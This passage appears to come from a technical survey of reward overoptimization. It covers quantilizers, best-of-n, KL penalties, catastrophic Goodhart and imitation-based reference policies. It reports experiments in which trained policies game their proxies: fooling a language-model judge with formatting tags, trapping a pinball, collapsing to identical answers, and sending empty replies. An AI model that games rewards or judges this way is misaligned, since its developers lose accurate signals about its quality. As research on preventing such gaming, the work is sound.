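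**The hidden reward can't fall below −c but has no upper limit.** The best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy, which guarantees the highest proxy reward minus c, or imitating the demonstrations, which guarantees their mean proxy reward minus k. A quantilizer leaves out low-scoring actions, which might be the only ones with a positive hidden reward. In the worst case, it then loses the full c, as the maximizer does, but earns less proxy reward.

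When the hidden reward has neither a floor nor a ceiling, only imitating the demonstrators has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than they did and another less often. A huge hidden loss on the first action and an offsetting gain on the second can leave the demonstrators' average unchanged while making the strategy's average arbitrarily low.

A ceiling is plausible for a narrow task in which the proxy simply omits some harms, as with the traffic proxy that left out waiting drivers. It is harder to defend for open-ended work, where actions can have large unmeasured benefits as well as harms. MIRI similarly reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

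### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games whose proxies an optimizer could exploit. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top-scoring portion of recorded human play, ranging from the top 50% to the top 1%. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

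| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time before falling, plus distance | Leaned forward and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
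| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy maximizer in all three games, but less than plain imitation in two of them. The results also don't follow the theory. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but it had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one game with a ceiling on the hidden reward.

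Part of the reason may be that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while Carey's networks only approximated one from limited recordings. The Video Pinball data contained 380 games, so a 0.01-quantilizer had about four to imitate. Hopper had 3,835 recordings, and leaning forward correlated with better true performance in them, so selecting the recordings with the most lean also selected good ones.

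### Repeated choices

The 1/q limit covers a single choice. If a system quantilizes each step of a sequence separately, the limits multiply, and a particular sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a harm requires three specific steps, and the reference policy takes each of them 1% of the time, independently, so it causes the harm once in a million attempts. If the proxy ranks all three steps in the top 10%, a 0.1-quantilizer takes each one 10% of the time and causes the harm once in a thousand attempts. To keep the limit at 10 for a sequence of ten steps, q would have to be about 0.79 at every step, which rules out only the fifth of actions that the proxy ranks lowest.

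This multiplication matters when harm depends on a combination of choices. If the harm from each choice is separate and unaffected by earlier choices, the expected harm from each, and therefore the total, rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

Quantilizing whole plans restores the original limit but makes the system less useful. Suppose a task requires ten good choices in a row, and the reference policy makes each one 10% of the time. One in 10 billion of its plans succeeds, and a 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans can raise that to at most one in a billion.

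Another approach limits how often the system visits each situation, or *state*, of a known environment. Let z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and let z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. Suppose the hidden harm is a non-negative penalty attached to each state, with an average of at most k under the reference policy. As in Taylor's proof, the worst case puts the entire penalty on the state with the largest ratio z(s)/z₀(s). The sequential version of a quantilizer therefore maximizes

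mean proxy reward − k × (largest value of z(s)/z₀(s)).

The best policy usually has to randomize, but with a constant discount factor, it can choose actions based only on the current state. Linear programming can find this policy in polynomial time. The policy doesn't always sample from the top fraction of states, because the environment may prevent the system from visiting states in the required proportions.

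This version avoids the compounding. If the states record whether all three harmful steps have occurred, capping the ratio at 10 limits the time spent in the harmful state to 10 times the reference policy's. But the states must record every combination of steps that could do harm.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, as when a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. They prove that if the corruption can take any form, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the worst possible value. To get a positive result, they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most m of the N states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common.

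Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))² per step. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, ordinary reinforcement learning can have a regret close to 1.

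How much randomizing helps depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that mostly maximizes but occasionally takes a random action still spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while an agent that randomizes over the two states picks the good one half the time. For the same reason, sampling from high-scoring policies doesn't help if most of them get their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general agent avoids this by choosing among policies that get their rewards from different states, but they consider it impractical because it would have to evaluate every policy.

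### Best-of-n as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can return only an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in n attempts is at most n times its reference probability. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and the expected hidden cost is at most n times the reference policy's.

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit as best-of-n and, by Taylor's optimality theorem, gets at least as much proxy reward. In the small example, best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer both give the exploit about 1% of the time. But best-of-10 gives an ordinary answer 35% of the time, so its true reward is 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the quantilizer.

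A developer can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing many answers and picking at random from the best tenth. If that tenth contains k answers, each answer drawn has at most a one in k chance of being returned, so the density ratio cannot exceed the number of draws divided by k, which is 10. More draws make the ranking more precise while the limit stays at 10, whereas in best-of-n every extra draw raises the limit.

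Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this means for true quality. They compare best-of-n with any other policy the developer might have wanted. Let C be the average density ratio of that comparison policy, R the largest possible reward, and ε² the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. Once n is large enough, and up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of the comparison policy by at most

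R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term comes from the reward model's errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average absolute error is at most ε times the square root of its average density ratio, and for best-of-n that ratio is at most n. (For a q-quantilizer, the same reasoning gives ε/√q.)

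Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n loses about ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, even with the best choice of n, the loss shrinks only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 would mean a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-n falls short because n controls both the search for good answers and the strength of the restraint. It does achieve the faster rate if n is well chosen and the comparison policy has no very large density ratios.

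Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the two roles. It draws n answers and calculates a cutoff score from them. It then considers the answers in turn, rejecting any below the cutoff and accepting each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favors high scores. Once n is large enough, extra draws cannot push the true reward below a guaranteed level. The method resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff, but it uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so raising an exploit's score can make the exploit more likely to be chosen.

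Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with right or wrong answers. These are the results for the language model Mistral-7B with up to 8,192 draws, as relative changes in accuracy from the reference policy:

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | +4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | ARMO, based on an 8-billion-parameter model | +64% | +53% |
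| Harder mathematics | OASST | −20% | +10% |
| Harder mathematics | ARMO | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with the weaker reward model but gave up some of the benefit with the stronger one. The comparison is biased toward pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting in each case but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues think this is because the tests mark every answer either right or wrong. The ideal policy then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its largest density ratio equals its average, which is when best-of-n can do nearly as well as any method.

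### Is a quantilizer an optimizer in disguise?

One objection is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is practically the same as an optimizer whose plans can be at most about n bits long. If that were right, quantilizing would do little more than restrict what a system can output.

A quantilizer can do about as well as an optimizer limited to n bits, and vice versa. The optimizer has at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ plans to choose from. If the base distribution favors short plans, the best of them has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will choose that plan or one that scores at least as well. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can list plans as though drawn from the base distribution. About one in 2ⁿ of these plans is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the optimizer can use about n bits to specify such a plan by its position on the list and reach the quantilizer's cutoff score.

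The two systems can therefore achieve similar proxy scores, but their hidden harms may still differ. The optimizer always carries out the same plan. If that plan has a base probability of one in a trillion, its density ratio is a trillion. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million would carry out that plan with a probability of at most one in a million.

The first half of the argument also depends on short plans being common in the base distribution. They may not be if the distribution comes from human behavior, since a short computer program can describe a plan that hardly anyone would follow. MIRI uses similar reasoning to answer the worry that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximizer. If the base distribution gives probability p to handing them over, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q.

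The objection is more persuasive when the base distribution carries no information about what people would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution in its analysis of decision rules that favor gaining power under many goals. Under a uniform distribution, harmful outcomes are less likely than harmless ones only if there are fewer of them.

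A quantilizer's guarantee is much weaker for very hard tasks. If the reference policy succeeds once in 10 attempts, q = 0.1 can be enough for reliable success, and hidden cost increases at most tenfold. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, q must be near one in a trillion, and the guarantee allows hidden cost to increase a trillionfold.

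## Does a KL penalty lower the pressure on the proxy?

A KL penalty lowers the pressure on a proxy by limiting how far the policy moves from its reference. The proxy still determines the direction of that movement, so a policy can stay close to its reference and perform much worse than the reference does. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, optimization can select for arbitrarily large errors even when the KL divergence is tiny.

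With the penalty, training maximizes

mean proxy reward − β × KL.

A large β heavily penalizes movement away from the reference policy, and β = 0 removes the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that this objective comes from optimal control theory and that Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual rationale that the penalty keeps the policy near the region that the reward model's training data covered.

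Language models write answers one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the usual calculation. For each token, the developer subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy from the log-probability under the current policy and multiplies the difference by β. Before multiplication by β, the differences add up to the logarithm of the whole answer's density ratio, and the average of this sum over many sampled answers is the KL divergence. The penalty applies at every token, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

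### The penalized optimum

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form. It gives answer a the probability

reference probability of a × exp(proxy reward of a / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the proxy reward, which equals β ln Z plus β times the log of this policy's density ratio. Substituting that into the objective for any other policy π gives

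β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from the policy above).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π is the policy above.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their proxy rewards. So if the worse answer has the higher proxy reward, it is more likely under the optimal policy at every β, and a stronger penalty only narrows the gap.

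The penalty also cannot separate the accurate part of a proxy from the inaccurate part. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the proxy as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious component. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each component contributes its own factor to an answer's probability, and raising β weakens both factors.

### The small example

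These are the exact optima for the three-answer example, in which the good answer scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, and the exploit scores 5 on the proxy but −10 on the true reward. The last row shows the 0.1-quantilizer for comparison.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Selected error | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
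| β = 7 | 88.6% | 11.2% | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| β = 2 | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.77 | −0.92 | 1.67 | 0.49 |
| β = 0.732 | 40.7% | 17.5% | 41.8% | 2.27 | −4.01 | 6.26 | 2.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 4.69 | −9.28 | 13.95 | 6.21 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99% | 1% | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the penalty cuts selected error from the pure maximizer's 14.99 to 1.67, and the policy has moved only 0.49 nats. But its true reward is still −0.92, well below the reference policy's 0.089. The best β, about 7, raises the true reward only to 0.092, and any β below about 3.9 does worse than no optimization.

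The 0.1-quantilizer moves 2.30 nats and earns 0.89. With β = 0.732, the penalized policy moves the same distance and earns −4.01.

The difference arises because the penalized optimum weights answers exponentially by their proxy score. A good answer scores 1 point higher than an ordinary one on the proxy, and an exploit scores 5 points higher. If the optimum multiplies the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by some factor, it multiplies the odds of an exploit over an ordinary one by the fifth power of that factor. Making good answers as common as ordinary ones takes a factor of about 9, which multiplies the exploit's odds by about 62,000.

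Unlike a quantilizer, the penalized optimum therefore depends on the size of a proxy error. If the exploit's proxy reward were 10 instead of 5, its probability at β = 1 would rise from 11% to 95%.

Sensitivity to the size of proxy scores is an advantage when extreme scores are correct. No policy with the same KL has a higher mean proxy reward than the penalized optimum. If the third answer were truly worth 5, the penalized policy at 2.30 nats would get a true reward of 2.27, and the quantilizer would get only 1.04. The example favors the quantilizer because the proxy's one serious error is in its highest score.

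### What the penalty did in training

A trained network only approximates the exact optimum, so we need experiments to tell what a penalty does in practice. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. At any given KL, the gold score was the same for every β. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would.

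At a given KL, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but the same gold scores. Proxy gain equals true gain plus selected error, so the extra proxy reward was all selected error. The higher proxy score is unsurprising given the exponential formula, because the exact optimum earns as much proxy reward as its KL allows. In this experiment, though, early stopping would have reached the same gold score with a smaller gap between proxy and gold.

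Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments for this reason, but warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

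In the small example, the penalty at least keeps the selected error finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to do this if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, as in power-law and lognormal distributions. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Their first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, there is another distribution with a mean as high as you like whose KL divergence from the original is within any limit above zero, however small.

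The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t. It multiplies the probabilities of all rewards above t by one factor and those of all other rewards by another. Because the rewards made more likely all exceed t, the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so as the threshold rises, the KL divergence approaches zero while the increase in mean reward stays at about c or more.

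The table shows the KL cost with c = 10 for a power law (p = 1/t³) and an exponential distribution (p = exp(−t)). The mean rises by about 15 in every power-law case and by about 10 in every exponential case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

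The power-law policy in the last row almost always behaves exactly like the reference policy. Once in 100,000 answers, it produces one with a proxy reward above a million. KL divergence weights that answer's log density ratio by its probability under this policy, so the answer adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

The exponential formula also fails under a heavy tail, because Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective is therefore unbounded above. Wahi's limit on selected error doesn't apply either, because it requires bounded errors.

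Kwa and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for light tails, the mean is bounded if the KL is bounded, and it approaches the reference mean as the KL goes to zero. Their third theorem extends the first to language models, provided that each step just appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. Under those conditions, any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities, so a language model could in principle implement the construction.

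Together these theorems give the result that Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero. Their true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's, so nearly all of the proxy gain comes from selecting for error. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward.

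### When the errors are light-tailed

A fourth theorem gives a favorable case. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the mean true reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero.

The exponential formula shows why. The exponential of the proxy reward is the exponential of the true reward times that of the error. If the two are independent, the reweighting raises the true reward just as it would if the proxy had no error. (Z must also stay finite at every β, as it does for normal distributions. With exponential errors, Z becomes infinite at some positive β.)

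In this favorable case, weakening the penalty always raises the true reward, so the good outcome doesn't depend on the penalty. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on learned rewards has worked.

They also show that heavy tails cause the same problem for methods other than KL penalties. Two further theorems, which assume that error and true reward are independent, cover a system that draws answers from the reference policy and keeps one at random from those with a proxy reward of at least t. This system is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a drawn answer reaches t.

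- **Heavy-tailed error.** As t rises, the mean true reward of the selected answers returns to the reference policy's mean. This requires the true reward to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. The error must also be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, under which a large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error.
- **Error with a tail thinner than any exponential.** As t rises, the mean true reward grows without limit, provided that the true reward itself has no upper limit.

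With heavy-tailed error, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error on an answer of ordinary quality. A quantilizer with a very small q then selects for large errors and does not improve quality, but its 1/q limit on hidden cost still holds.

The favorable results require the proxy's error to be independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers whose true reward is outside the range −1 to 1. Inside that range, its error is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet above a high proxy cutoff, middling answers with large positive errors vastly outnumber excellent answers, so the mean true reward levels off at about 1 however high the cutoff goes.

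### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it.

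Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best sequence they found had only a modest score and was very unlikely under Llama 2, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats, but its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy with the same KL could instead sample exclusively from the top one in 600,000 of Llama 2's answers. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out a heavier tail.

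The researchers had to add heavy-tailed errors artificially to see the predicted failure. They simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. With normally distributed errors, the true reward rose throughout. With lognormal errors or Student's t errors, which have power-law tails, it rose and then declined, usually after 100 to 1,000 draws. With Lévy errors, which have tails so heavy that their mean is not finite, it never rose significantly above zero.

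They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software continually adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its text was mostly that word, and its proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

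### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that catastrophic policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, proxy reward and KL are more likely to both grow, possibly along with true reward. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. A policy can then get more proxy reward by making its exploits more severe, and stay within the KL target by making them rarer or by lowering true quality. Once the proxy reward is large, lowering quality reduces it less.

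A bounded reward rules out the infinite case but can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the reward, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same penalty.

Their measurements are hard to reconcile with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed, independent errors should never cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality, because answers that the proxy badly overrates may have features that people dislike. If so, the kinds of answers the proxy overrates matter more in practice than the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without the independence assumption.

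### Where the penalty is cheapest

A policy can also concentrate its changes in the part of a response that earns the most reward for the least KL penalty. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that learn mathematics without an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one, so agreement serves as a proxy for correctness.

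Their lemma concerns a common form of the token-level penalty, r − ln r − 1, where r is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty adds up over the reasoning and the final answer, but the reward depends only on the final answer. Forcing a few answer tokens into one fixed form therefore adds much less to the penalty than forcing hundreds of reasoning tokens, and is enough to produce agreement.

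Suppose training raises the probability of each affected token from 10% to 100%. The KL penalty is then 1.4 per token before multiplying by β. With β = 0.005, the value Ye and colleagues used, the total penalty is 0.02 for a three-token answer and 2.1 for 300 tokens of reasoning. The reward for agreement is at most 1, so it can outweigh the penalty for the answer but not the penalty for the reasoning.

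The lemma's argument is informal and doesn't describe the exact penalized optimum. Suppose the reference policy's reasoning leads to 12 half the time and to 7 the other half, and its written answer fails to match its reasoning once in 1,000 times. A policy can always answer 12 by making the reasoning that leads to 12 more common, which adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the reference. Keeping the reasoning as it was and overwriting every 7 with a 12 adds about 3.5 nats, so an exact optimizer would change the reasoning. The lemma is better read as describing what gradual training tends to do, since the reward signal acts directly on the answer tokens and a model can learn to favor one answer on every problem.

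The measurements fit that reading. Under majority voting, KL rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. With prolonged training, the model ended up giving the same answer to entire batches of problems, and accuracy fell almost to zero even though the overall KL remained low. But all these runs used the same penalty, so they don't show that the penalty caused the change to concentrate in the answer.

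Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by blocking training updates on the answer tokens, so that agreement could improve only through the reasoning. Training was also stable when those tokens received a quarter of the normal reward signal, but accuracy slowly degraded at half and quickly collapsed at three quarters. They also checked whether blocking the updates had moved the collapse into the reasoning, and found no sign that the reasoning had become uniform across solutions.

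Some developers average the KL penalty over a response's tokens instead of summing it, as *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) does for a materials science model. With averaging, the same change to a short final answer is penalized less in a longer response, because the average includes more unchanged tokens.

### Who still uses the penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when the reward comes from a rule, such as a comparison with a known answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the teams behind the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo as having dropped it. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four studies from 2025 that reported better performance without it.

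One reason to drop the KL penalty is that a fixed reference holds the policy back when a task requires large changes. Another is that computing the penalty requires running a second model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and its reference didn't both fit in the memory of its two processors.

Others keep the penalty, mostly for stability. Ackermann and colleagues report that the Kimi team kept it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that removing the penalty is often unwise because a language model has a huge range of possible outputs and seldom receives a reward, so it can drift into incoherent text. CatalyticMLLM's developers kept the penalty to stop the model from damaging its language, losing its formatting and exploiting the reward.

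A penalty that measures distance from a recent snapshot of the policy is instead meant to keep each update close to the data used to compute it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing such a penalty made errors increase during training when rewards came only at the end of a task.

KL penalties toward the original reference model are often very small. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, was trained with β = 0.001. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the exact optimal policy at that setting multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so it maximizes reward almost as if there were no penalty. Such a penalty can slow training, but it barely changes the policy that training would eventually reach.

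Experiments with small penalties show this kind of delay. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics until just before its score on unseen competition problems began to fall. They continued training from that point, using the best version so far as the reference. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only postponed the fall. A penalty of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty of 0.005 delayed but didn't prevent collapse in a small model rewarded for its own confidence.

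The ARMOR experiment rewarded correct answers, so the failure was in generalization. The model's reward on its training problems kept rising while its performance on new problems fell. Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the direction in which the penalty measures KL. The penalty is large when a policy produces answers that are rare under the reference policy, but small when it stops producing common ones. For example, a policy that always uses a method the reference policy uses 20% of the time has a KL of only 1.6 nats, even though it no longer uses any other method.

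Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the KL penalty under three kinds of reward. They measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer for the reward model, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics for the other two.

| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
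| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The KL penalty helped when the policy could exploit the reward, and it helped most with the judge. Without the penalty, policies learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one's. The policies are small, and Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength for each setting.

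These results are more favorable to the penalty than Gao and colleagues' experiment, but Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL, while Ackermann and colleagues compared the outcomes of whole training runs. In a whole run, a penalty can help simply by keeping the policy from moving too far.

Restricting distance is one way to get this benefit. Ackermann and colleagues' own method instead penalizes the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes have little effect on the proxy reward. It outperformed the KL penalty in all seven comparisons, but they caution that it could still settle on a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong.

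## Does a different distance or reference policy do better than the usual KL penalty?

A different distance or reference policy can do better than the usual KL penalty. In the three-answer example, a chi-squared penalty reaches a true reward of 0.47, while the best KL penalty reaches 0.092. Alternatives have also beaten KL penalties in experiments on language models, image generators and simulated environments. A policy can improve by staying closer to the reference policy, or by moving just as far but selecting less proxy error, and only a few of the experiments show which happened.

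### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL penalty protects the true reward only if the reference policy is trustworthy. For a language model, the reference is a network trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to such an imitator and still behave very differently from the people it imitates.

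This happens because KL divergence depends on direction. Training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving almost no probability to something the person does, but very little for giving some probability to something the person never does. If a person never deletes files and the imitator deletes them 1% of the time, the person's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that always deletes files has a KL of 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite KL from the person.

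Better imitation does not remove this gap, because a careful imitator should be unsure what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some simple event first happens, then starts maximizing reward. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two programs. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator must give the longer program a weight of about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then has a KL of at most 14 nats from the imitator, however long it goes on maximizing reward.

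Their general theorem states that when something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose KL from the imitator depends only on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and the target score. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have yet to happen. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

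The theorem, like *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them, and nobody can compute the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a real language model. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Instead of a KL penalty, they gave the policy a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

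The policy, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets half the maximum reward, and many more replies fit in a conversation when they are empty. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few empty replies from the teacher, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. The 20-nat policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

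A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the reference policy shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often real teachers fall silent in this way in the training data, but they think it is less often than that, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment better supports their advice to limit total KL instead of average KL per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average per token was lower, but silent turns were just as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

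Learned reference policies can also be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks and found that the networks' predicted variance collapsed toward zero away from the demonstrations. Part of the KL penalty is the squared difference between the trained and reference policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's variance. If the reference's standard deviation shrinks tenfold, this part grows a hundredfold and pulls the trained policy toward the reference's average actions, which may be poor. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference whose variance grows away from the data, and the robots learned faster and better. But greater variance also loosens the penalty in unfamiliar situations,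 where Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced system to exploit it.

### An imitator that asks for help

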